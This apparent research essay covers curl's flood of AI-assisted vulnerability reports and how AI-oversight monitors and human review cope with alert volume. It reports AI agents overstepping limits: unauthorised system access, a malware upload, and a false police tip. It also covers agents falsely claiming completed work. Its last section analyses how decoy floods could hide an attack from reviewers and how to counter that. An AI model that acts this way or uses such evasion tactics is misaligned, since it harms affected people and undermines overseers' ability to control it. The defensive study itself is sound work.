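One flaw from 2026 affects only programs that use a rarely needed and largely obsolete option, not the curl command itself. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* rates its severity as low. *CVE-2026-10536* (2026) from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists it as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10. A company that sorts its alerts by such scores would put this flaw near the top of its queue.

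Stenberg says a large American power infrastructure company asked him to update an old copy of libcurl that its scanner had flagged on its computers. He could not, because another program had installed the file and only that program's makers could safely replace it.

### The serious flaw

On 15 September 2026, several weeks before curl joined OSS-Scanner, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, used the same scanner to find a flaw in curl that the curl team rated high, the second most serious of its four levels. The previous flaw with that rating dated from October 2023.

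The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. According to Stenberg, the attack begins when a program starts uploading a file to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload and then cancels it in a particular way, which leaves curl with an outdated reference to memory it has released. The server's next data lands in that memory, and curl can end up running code the attacker has chosen.

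An attack would be hard to carry out. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, and the attacker must know how memory is arranged on the victim's machine, which differs from system to system. Most attempts would probably just crash the program, so the team did not rate the flaw as critical.

The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

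By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. If about 15% of reports were real throughout the year, the team must have received around 540. Only one of the flaws it had announced by mid-October was rated high severity. If the team had been able to open only 80 of every 200 reports and had chosen them at random, it would have had a 60% chance of not opening the report of that flaw.

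In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) responds to people who tell him to ignore AI-generated reports. He argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it only leaves users exposed. The September flaw supports him, since a rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded the report of it.

The report was excellent, included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and got attention straight away, so this case doesn't show that the flood nearly hid the flaw. A serious flaw would be more likely to be missed if the reporter described it badly or mistook it for a minor one.

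After November's batch, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in the scanner programme if the findings stayed so trivial. Leaving would reduce the load, and it might not stop Anthropic from reporting the next serious finding, since the scanner's only serious one so far came before curl had joined.

### Policy or better models

The project changed its intake rules several times while AI models were improving, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

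| Period | Intake rules | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | HackerOne, with bounty | About one report in six confirmed |
| 2025 | HackerOne, with bounty | More than twice the earlier volume, fewer than one in 20 confirmed |
| February 2026 | GitHub, no bounty | Far fewer reports |
| March–June 2026 | HackerOne, no bounty | About double the 2025 rate or more, 15–16% confirmed by April |
| July 2026 | Closed | One report, by private email |
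| August to late October 2026 | HackerOne, no bounty | About ten reports a day by the end |

Ending the bounty seemed to have worked in February. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially", though he suspected that the move to GitHub had also helped, because people who sent slop might not yet have found the new address. Early in the month, he had thought that ending the bounty might make little difference.

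The return to HackerOne was a better test of the bounty's effect, because people could again submit reports through the same platform as before, but for no money. The number of reports rose past its old level, so the lack of a bounty did not keep people away. The slop did not return, perhaps because money had attracted it or because better models had stopped producing it.

Several facts suggest that better AI models improved the reports. In December 2025, while curl was still paying, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of that week's six reports were slop, so good and bad AI-assisted reports were both arriving before the rules changed. Many other projects saw the same change in 2026, although they had not ended a bounty at the same time. Maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel,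 Python and more than 20 other projects confirmed the change in an informal poll by Stenberg. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he credits better tools, since HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain the change.

curl was not alone in the earlier rise in bad reports either. Once Stenberg began to speak out about slop, he heard from many other projects with the same problem, according to Brockmeier. A project did not need a bounty to attract it. At the FOSDEM talk, someone from a project that had never offered one described a 600% increase in such reports. curl may have attracted more than its share because it was famous, paid money and was easy to report to, but nobody has tested this.

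Publicity may have added to the volume in 2026. On 11 May Stenberg wrote that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had found only one vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, says the post set off a surge of research and reports. The day with 18 reports came three days after the post. But the rate had already doubled by April, so the post can explain only some of the later growth. AISLE had an interest in the story, since it was advertising six vulnerabilities it had found in curl.

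Better models therefore seem to be the main reason that both the quality and the volume of reports rose in 2026. Ending the bounty may have helped keep the slop away, but measuring that effect would require comparing curl with similar projects that kept paying bounties.

Ending payments probably also made severity labels more useful. The bounty paid up to 20 times as much for a critical flaw as for a minor one, and Stenberg thought this was why people labelled every report critical. That made the label useless for triage. There was nothing to gain by exaggerating the 45 claims that the scanner sent in November, and it rated 44 of them low.

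### Bans, fees and tests

The team tried to deter bad reporters before it ended the bounty. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, but this matters only to people who plan to keep using the account. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough.

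Stenberg considered charging a fee that the project would refund for a good report. If the fee were $10 and a minor flaw earned $500, someone whose reports were right once in 200 times would earn an average of $2.50 per report and lose $9.95 in fees, so they would no longer profit from sending them. Someone who was right one time in six would still profit, earning about $83 per report and losing about $8 in fees.

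Stenberg rejected the idea because it seemed hostile for an open project and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. It would suit curl even less now that there is no bounty. A careful reporter would pay about $8 per report and earn nothing, while a company that scans code on a large scale could easily afford the fee.

The project could reject many false reports automatically by requiring every reporter to send a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, and running it before anyone reads the report. The report of the invented HTTP/3 attack would have failed this test. Reproducers used to take skill to write, but Stenberg says a reporter now needs only "a prompt or two".

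Such a test can show that something goes wrong but not whether it matters. November's 45 findings came with reproducers, but 36 of them were only bugs. Many of the newer reports describe strange combinations of options that no real program would use. Someone who knows how people use curl still has to judge whether a problem matters, and Stenberg finds that AI models are bad at this and that human reporters are often no better.

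curl's developers also run several AI code analysers themselves, and by February these tools had helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. Each flaw they fix is one that outsiders can no longer report. But the code keeps changing, and new features bring new flaws.

### Closing for a month

In July 2026 the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. The announcement, *curl summer of bliss* (2026), told anyone with an emergency to buy a contract or wait until 3 August.

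During the break, only one report reached Stenberg, by private email, and he ignored it. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the maintainers' relief and the improvements they finally had time to make. Stenberg had heard of no attack resulting from the break, but said it was too early to know.

Closing the intake is the only response certain to reduce the number of reports received, but it blocks good and bad reports alike. If Tong had found the September flaw on 1 July, the team might not have heard about it for 33 days. The pause also didn't stop people from producing reports. Other projects where Stenberg helps with security kept receiving them all month, and by October curl was getting about ten a day.

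### Handling minor flaws in public

That October surge led to the next change. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity as public GitHub issues, and only reports of high or critical flaws remain private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that in recent years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity.

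He doesn't expect this to reduce the work each report needs, but he hopes more people will share it by assessing claims, proposing fixes and helping to write advisories. Whenever curl publishes a fix, researchers with AI tools immediately search it for mistakes, and under the new policy they can do so before the release. Public issues should also let reporters see whether someone has already described their flaw.

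The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before users have the fix, possibly several weeks before. How much they gain depends on how easily they could have found it themselves. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that secrecy is pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else may publish them the next day. This argument is strongest for flaws that many people have reported, and weaker for flaws that took unusual skill or an unreleased model to find.

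The policy also relies on reporters to recognise a serious flaw before they post it. Stenberg thinks the risk is low because researchers almost never understate a problem, but his experience comes largely from years when reporters gained by exaggerating. If somebody posts a serious flaw as a minor one, it will sit among dozens of trivial issues, and an attacker might notice it before the maintainers do.

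The November batch was the first large test. Stenberg posted the 45 findings over several days to avoid overloading the team, and the maintainers soon made an initial assessment of all of them. By 18 November they still had 11 bugs to fix and had not started on another 23 that the scanner had classed as ordinary.

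## How much AI monitors flag, and how much people can review

The curl team could stop accepting reports for a month, but a company that runs AI models will keep getting alerts from its monitors for as long as people use the models. The monitors check for users who misuse a model, for instance to steal passwords, and for AI agents that do something nobody asked for. Both kinds of incident leave traces in the transcript of a session, which is one conversation or task from start to finish.

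### From a session to a reviewer

People can't read every transcript, so software reads them first. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a second AI model gives each step of a session a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the operator chooses a threshold. If any step reaches the threshold, the monitor flags the session. The system may then block the agent, alert a person, or leave the transcript for someone to investigate later.

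Blocking prevents harm only if the monitor finishes its check before the agent acts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data. The agent doesn't wait for the result, so the action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI therefore advises customers to have a person approve consequential actions.

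In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the monitor the company then built for such tests, which blocks some actions before they happen, and older monitors that read transcripts afterwards.

| What the monitor covers | When it checks | What a flag can do |
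|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, requests that let it recognise a continuing conversation | While the agent works, sometimes after the action | Stop the conversation and alert the customer |
| OpenAI, other requests through the same interface | While the agent works, sometimes after the action | Alert the customer |
| OpenAI, requests through its Chat Completions interface | Never (other safety checks apply) | Nothing |
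| Anthropic, attempts to escape a test environment | Before the action | Block it, end the task and alert a person |
| Anthropic, most other internal work by agents | Afterwards | Prompt an investigation |

OpenAI leaves part of the review to the customer. An alert gives at most a category of concern, so the customer has to look up what the agent did and compare it with the task. OpenAI stresses that a flag does not establish wrongdoing. False positives can disrupt legitimate work, because there is no general way to resume a conversation once the monitor has stopped it.

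### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. It had used an AI agent to pick out the tests that might have had internet access, but the agent missed some. In August the company came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Anthropic's model Claude reviewed all of these and found the same four incidents, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as serious.

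At Erbacher's pace of five minutes an item, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts would have taken about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 480 people. Fewer than one in a million of those transcripts belonged to a known incident.

The search found every incident that Anthropic already knew about, which is encouraging, but it can't show how many unknown ones it missed. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the original three incidents, and the new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. More reviewers would not have helped, because the monitor would not have sent them the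 transcript.

In another part of its work, Anthropic did run short of human review. Models learn by practising on tasks called training environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was creating environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each, and problems began to appear faster than they were being fixed. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

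Anthropic also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. This resembles what happens when security analysts stop trusting their alarms. But Anthropic doesn't give the reviewers' reasons, and they may just have misjudged difficult cases. Anthropic has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

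### The audit budget and the saturation floor

The audit budget caps the share of activity that a monitor may send for review. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues set it at 2% in a 2024 paper on controlling untrusted AI models. Pramod and colleagues apply the limit to harmless sessions only, which makes it a maximum false-positive rate. The two limits are almost the same in practice because misuse is rare and nearly all flagged sessions are harmless.

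If reviewers can check at most 1% of sessions on a service with 1,000,000 sessions a day, they can check 10,000 a day. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 104 people working eight-hour days.

The operator normally sets the threshold as low as the budget allows, to catch as many incidents as possible. But sometimes even the highest threshold flags too much. The table uses invented numbers to show how a monitor performs on a day with 100 incidents among the million sessions.

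| Threshold | Harmless sessions flagged | Incidents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 (8%) | 97 |
| 9 | 50,000 (5%) | 94 |
| 10 | 30,000 (3%) | 90 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 |

This monitor gives 3% of harmless sessions the highest possible score, 10. Any threshold that flags sessions at all will flag at least that 3%, so the operator can't meet a 1% budget. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor. The team could open a random third of the sessions that scored 10, but would expect to find only about 30 of the 90 incidents among them.

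Longer sessions are more likely to trigger a false alarm, because a single top score of 10 at any step is enough for a flag. Suppose that each harmless step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring 10, independently of the other steps. A harmless session of 60 steps then has a 3% chance of being flagged, and one of 600 steps has a 26% chance. Real steps are not independent, so the actual increase would be less regular.

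A finer scale can lower the floor. With the models they ran themselves, Pramod and colleagues scored each step five times and averaged the scores, so a step got a 10 only if all five scores were 10. Averaging doesn't help when the monitor consistently gives a harmless session the top score.

### What monitors find at a 10% budget

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The transcripts cover decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and prompt injection attacks, in which an agent obeys an instruction that an outsider has hidden in something it reads, such as an email.

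One decomposition attack in the collection has 72 messages. The user asks the agent to find a company's employee portal, draft an email from the IT department, open an email account and send the draft to staff. The agent collects the passwords that come back, logs in and, near the end, emails the stolen data to the attacker. Unrelated harmless requests between these steps dilute the attack within a single session. A monitor that reads one message at a time may detect little wrong with most of them.

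The researchers measured how many attacks each monitor flagged when limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless sessions. They also checked whether the first flag came in time, meaning after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives results for four monitors that all ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged in time | Prompt injections flagged | Flagged in time |
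|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, for the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, for the intent of the requests | 96% | 17% | Can't meet the budget | Can't meet the budget |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The second monitor did best at flagging decomposition attacks but had a saturation floor of 63% on prompt injections. The floor was that high because every harmless session in the prompt-injection test contained a malicious instruction that the agent had refused to follow. A monitor that scores how harmful the text sounds can hardly distinguish these sessions from real attacks, but one that scores what the agent did usually can.

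The poor timing on decomposition attacks comes almost entirely from flags that are too early. A reviewer who opens the password case after the first few messages sees an agent looking up a company's website, and could reasonably close the case as a false positive.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors work. Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools' replies, so the sessions may be tidier than real ones. The researchers chose the best thresholds using the same sessions they tested on. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of decomposition attacks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

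A 10% review budget is also generous. On a service with a million sessions a day, it would mean about 100,000 reviews a day, enough work for more than 1,000 people. With a smaller budget, the monitors would probably flag fewer attacks.

### Refused requests still take up review

The benchmark also contains 1,644 sessions in which the AI refuses to continue with an attack. The researchers made them by copying harmful sessions up to some point and then having the AI decline. In some, it refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does harm.

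Most of the monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the sessions in which the AI refused from the start, although they were set to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless sessions. Even monitors told to judge the agent's actions did this. One monitor that read the whole conversation typically scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

Suppose 5% of harmless sessions contain such a refusal, and the monitor flags 40% of those sessions and 10% of the other harmless ones. Sessions with refusals would then make up about 17% of the false alarms. An AI model that learns to refuse more attacks would therefore cause less harm but still leave reviewers with many flagged transcripts to read.

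Whether these flags are a waste depends on what the reviewers are looking for. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A team that wants to find and ban malicious users may want to see failed attempts, since the same person may try again. For a team that needs to stop harm in progress, the alert is accurate but unimportant, like a report of a scan the network already blocked.

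Software could move many of these sessions to a separate, slower queue, because a refusal is usually easy to recognise in a transcript. It would also have to check that the agent did nothing afterwards, since an AI can decline a request and then carry out a reworded version of it.

### Agents that claim to have finished

An agent can also do harm by reporting work it never did, which Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer it has changed a booking and refunded $686, but the database shows neither. False success is hard to notice because the customer believes the matter is settled and doesn't complain.

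Advani studied 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions in which a program checked the final state of the database. The agents failed 1,730 tasks and falsely claimed success in 616 of those. Advani then compared AI judges, which read the transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task, with a much simpler detector that learned which words and phrases tend to appear in false claims.

When each could flag 10% of sessions, the simple detector found 72% of the false successes and the best AI judge found 13%. Flagging sessions at random would have found 10%.

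The two results come from different mixes of sessions. Advani's precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's sessions but nearly half of the judge's. With so many to find, even a perfect judge that flagged one session in ten could have caught only about a fifth of them. The judge still performed poorly, since its published results imply that it would have found roughly 15% of the false successes in the detector's mix.

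The judges rated sessions that ended with a claim of success as more complete, whether or not the agent had done the work, apparently because of the confident language. Removing the final message helped the best judge only a little, and giving it the full task specification did not help further.

Half of the simple detector's flags at the 10% rate were false alarms, and a version trained on airline sessions did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa. But it takes about a millisecond per session, compared with four seconds for an AI judge, so an operator could easily run it on every session.

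For this kind of incident, checking the database is better than reading the transcript more carefully, because a program can check whether the refund is there without using any of the audit budget. Only 3% of the failures in the telecom part of the study were false successes, compared with 45–48% in the airline and retail parts. Advani thinks this may be because the simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, but the study had only one such group of tasks.

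### Ranking the false alarms

An operator has to decide which of a monitor's alarms to open first. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several safety monitors and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of their alarms concerned safe sessions. The monitors' scores hardly helped to separate these false alarms from genuine ones, because both often scored about the same.

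Their program puts the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the queue. It learns from a few dozen sessions that people have confirmed as safe, without needing verdicts on any alarms. Those sessions look different from false alarms, which are also safe sessions, because the monitor let the first group through and flagged the second. The program adjusts for this difference, then combines the rankings of several models to reduce the effect of chance.

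The main test had 510 alarms, 239 of them false. The table shows how many false alarms each method placed in the part of the queue that a reviewer had time to open. The new method's figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Alarms reviewed | New method | AI model that judges each alarm again | Monitor's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| 52 (10%) | 37 | 28 | 24 |
| 104 (20%) | 65 | 50 | 50 |

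The best earlier method of the same kind found 17 false alarms among the first 27. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, the new method found 94 in the first 5% of the queue, and the earlier one found 66.

Starting with the alarms most likely to be false can clear harmless sessions out of the queue and show the operator what the monitor gets wrong. But a reviewer with time for 27 alarms would find only about four genuine ones this way, fewer than by picking at random. A team looking for incidents should start with the alarms most likely to be genuine.

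Reversing the order would probably help only a little. The program ranks a randomly chosen false alarm ahead of a randomly chosen genuine one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm in force until a person has looked at it. If an overloaded team instead closed the first 104 alarms unread, it would dismiss about 39 genuine ones.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

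On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was in an automated test that required it to think up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages was a police page about the murder, with a form for witnesses.

Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on a real website. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but the company said they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic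 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so no detective spent time on it. The filter worked in this case, but a nervous witness might write a tip just as short and vague, and the filter might block that too.

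The same tip was also an incident for Anthropic, which did not discover it in its test logs until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). On 7 October the company told the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic had acknowledged in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact, which may explain the delay. A company that samples 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of never reading any given one. A monitor could also easily have missed the session, because the model did nothing more technical than fill in a public form, which its instructions allowed.

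Flagging every form an agent submitted would have caught the tip. But the test involved tasks on random web pages, so it would probably also have flagged many harmless searches and sign-ups, and someone would still have had to find the police form among them. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

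## Whether real attacks could be buried among decoys in AI oversight

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for 72 days, although nobody had tried to distract the company's reviewers. An adversary could try to cause such a delay on purpose by filling the review queue with decoys. The argument that this would work has four premises:

1. People can review only a small part of what AI systems do.
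2. Decoys are cheap, and triage lets them through to reviewers.
3. Sending decoys does not expose the sender.
4. The real attack succeeds if reviewers miss it or reach it late.

The adversary could be a person misusing an AI model or an AI agent acting against its operator's wishes. Some of the premises are much stronger for one than for the other.

### No documented case

Nobody has publicly documented an adversary hiding a real attack by flooding the reviewers of an AI system with decoys. The idea is well known, however. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists it as "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data", which covers both false detections and floods of minor agent actions that need human review. MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), rates the technique "Feasible", meaning that it has worked in research (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The higher ratings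 are "Demonstrated", for techniques that have worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized", for those that an attacker has used in a real incident.

The rating alone is weak evidence, because the same catalogue rates deepfake phishing as only "Feasible" yet cites a reported case in which a fake finance chief cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The entry on chaff, by contrast, cites no case, though companies may have seen floods that they never reported. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that public databases of AI incidents record harm only once it has become public.

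The nearest known case involves dilution rather than decoys. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. The unrelated requests made the traffic look ordinary, whereas decoys would have had to look suspicious enough to reach a reviewer.

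### AI reviewers and the limits of human review

Human reviewers can read only a limited number of alerts. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 20 agents that each raise four to six borderline alerts an hour, or 80 to 120 in total. At Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour, reading them would take seven to ten people.

A fixed limit on alerts can lose an attack that a detector has found. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replayed recorded computer activity through a group of five detectors and allowed ten alerts in a set period. Four of the five detectors agreed on two alerts about a real attack, but the limit discarded both because earlier alerts had filled the queue. A higher limit kept them. On another recording, which contained two attacks, a limit of ten kept both and a limit of five lost both.

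AI review can be scaled up as the number of decoys grows, but it can also dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI triage in a simulated company network modelled on Google's. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw and also closed the alerts for 31–44% of the attacks.

The team in the earlier example can review 1,009 alerts a day and receives 9 real ones and 1,000 ordinary false alarms. The table shows how many real incidents it would find with and without AI triage at these rates.

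| | No decoys | 9,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| People pick alerts at random | 9 | 0.9 |
| AI triage first, then people | 5–6 | 5–6 |

On a quiet day, AI triage misses three or four incidents that people would have found, but during the flood it catches four or five that they would have missed. An operator could therefore switch it on only when the queue exceeds capacity. These figures depend on the model discarding decoys as readily as ordinary false alarms, which is optimistic if an adversary has designed the decoys to look real.

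Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same errors. If ten reviewers each independently missed one attack in ten, all ten would miss only one attack in ten billion. Ten copies of one model might all miss nearly one in ten. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge can also make the same errors as the agents it evaluates.

People also decide the serious cases. In Canale's final design, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close only some of the rest. In three simulated worlds, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded, and the model closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new worlds, it closed four attacks. The design limits the damage from the model's mistakes, but any decoy that looks risky enough also goes straight to analysts.

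### The price of a convincing decoy

Suppose a service flags 10,000 sessions a day, which is as many as its reviewers can open. An adversary who adds 10,000 flagged decoys a day halves the chance that reviewers open any particular session. At an invented price of 10 cents a session, this costs $1,000 a day. Reducing the chance to 10% takes 90,000 decoys and costs $9,000 a day. A government could afford this for months, but most fraudsters could not, which is the attacker's dilemma that Huang and Zhu described. An AI agent doesn't bear this cost, because its operator pays for the computing.

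A decoy must also look bad enough for the monitor to flag it. Monitors flag plenty of harmless activity, including many sessions in which the AI refused a request. But MITRE's entry describes floods of low-severity events, which draw attention away from a serious attack only if reviewers treat all alerts alike. If they open the most serious alerts first, the adversary needs decoys that look as serious as the attack.

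Such decoys also put a human misuser's account at risk. A session that looks like an attempt to steal passwords can get the account banned even if the attempt was never meant to succeed. The decoy therefore has to trigger the monitoring software and then convince the reviewer that it is harmless, ideally after a long investigation. This is possible but much harder than producing a large volume of text, so the assumption that decoys are easy to make is only partly true.

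### What a flood reveals about its sender

A flood of decoys is itself a warning, but a smaller increase may go unnoticed on a busy service, where the number of flagged sessions varies widely from day to day. Suppose that a service usually flags between 8,000 and 14,000 sessions a day, and that reviewers can open 10,000. On a day with 8,000 flags, an adversary could add 3,000 decoys without exceeding the normal range, but reviewers would still open 91% of the queue. To reduce that share to 10%, the adversary would have to push the total to 100,000, about seven times the busiest normal day.

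A flood small enough to escape notice therefore hides little while the team has spare capacity. A day that brings 14,000 flags without any adversary is more dangerous, because the team leaves 29% of them unopened. Operators create this gap when they plan for average days.

Operators may also overlook a flood if they count alerts separately for each agent. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, coordinated alerts from many agents can look like independent events, and overwhelmed staff may mute whole channels. Those channels would stay muted after the flood ended, just as an exception added to a detection rule stays in place.

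Tracing the decoys to one account would end a simple attack, but an attacker can open more accounts. The reseller network that Anthropic described replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic still detected the network despite its size, and linked accounts in these campaigns through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical details of the requests.

An AI agent is in a different position, because it normally works inside a system that its operator controls and logs.

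| | Human misuser | AI agent inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the decoys | The misuser | The operator |
| Where decoys can come from | Many accounts | The agent and any sub-agents it can start |
| What can link the decoys | Payments, timing, technical details | The operator's own logs |
| What the operator can do | Ban accounts, which may return | Pause the agent and withdraw its access |

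The logs identify an agent only if the operator keeps them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent a permanent identity tied to a named person and capping the number of sub-agents, and they warn against shared credentials. An agent that floods its reviewers then draws attention to itself. Without these measures, the operator might know something is wrong but not which agent to stop.

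None of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an agent producing decoys to distract its reviewers. An agent could still flood them unintentionally, for instance by retrying a blocked action hundreds of times. The operator can pause the agent without first deciding whether the flood was deliberate.

### When a late review is enough

Decoys would add little to some attacks, which succeed before a person could review them even with an empty queue. Among the attacks that Pramod and colleagues collected, the typical interval between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completed attack was only two messages for prompt injection attacks and ten for decomposition attacks. An agent can produce two messages in seconds, and a review afterwards would be too late to recall stolen data.

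Delay matters more when harm continues or repeats. A person who uses a model to defraud people every day can continue until someone reviews the case. A late review still has some value because the operator can ban the person, repair the monitor and warn victims.

If an action has to wait for human approval, leaving the request unread blocks the attack, so the attacker needs the reviewer to approve the request without checking it properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. A software guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer had seen about 44 requests and had a 40% chance of approving a malicious one.

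Turan did not test people, but Anthropic did. According to the website Hyrax, testers who had to approve an AI coding agent's commands blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect was far too optimistic. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during a session.

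Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automated review the default in its coding tool, so it had a stake in the result. Still, the low figures suggest that an adversary may not need decoys where people approve routine requests all day.

### Grouping alerts by source

The most direct defence is to treat all alerts from one source as one case. If all 9,000 decoys come from a single account, the queue grows by one item. The table shows how the benefit declines as the adversary uses more accounts, assuming that each ordinary alert has its own source and that a grouped case takes no longer to review than a single alert.

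| Accounts sending the 9,000 decoys | Cases in the queue | Real incidents found, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 9.0 |
| 90 | 1,099 | 8.3 |
| 900 | 1,909 | 4.8 |
| 9,000 | 10,009 | 0.9 |

Linking accounts can restore much of the benefit. If a shared payment method connects 900 accounts, they become one case again.

Grouping also helps find attacks that leave weak signs in several places. In Canale's simulation, simple rules applied to each event separately found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1%. A program that combined signals about the same person or machine found 49% with a limit of ten. However, the simulated network had unusually complete records. On a log of real activity, Canale's programs found the planned test attacks within the false-positive limit only once.

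A flood of alerts from one account may include a real attack. If only one of 9,001 alerts is real, a reviewer who opens ten will almost certainly miss it. The reviewer should suspend the account because of the flood, then have software search the remaining alerts. This works particularly well against an AI agent, since its operator can stop it before anyone finds the harmful action.

### Random audits and seeded tests

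An adversary who knows how a monitor ranks alerts can try to make decoys rank above the attack. A random audit removes that advantage. If reviewers open a random 10% of all alerts, each real alert has a 10% chance of being reviewed, however many decoys there are.

The guarantee holds only if review capacity grows with the queue. Ten per cent of 1,009 alerts is about 101 reviews, or about eight hours of work at five minutes each. Ten per cent of 10,009 is about 1,001 reviews, or 83 hours. If the team can still do only 101, each real alert's chance of being reviewed falls to about 1%.

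If each alert has a 10% chance of being reviewed, the chance that reviewers open at least one alert from an attack rises to 52% when the attack causes seven alerts and 90% when it causes 22. Random audits are therefore better at finding repeated misconduct than a single disastrous act. A team could spend part of its time on random audits and the rest on the most serious alerts.

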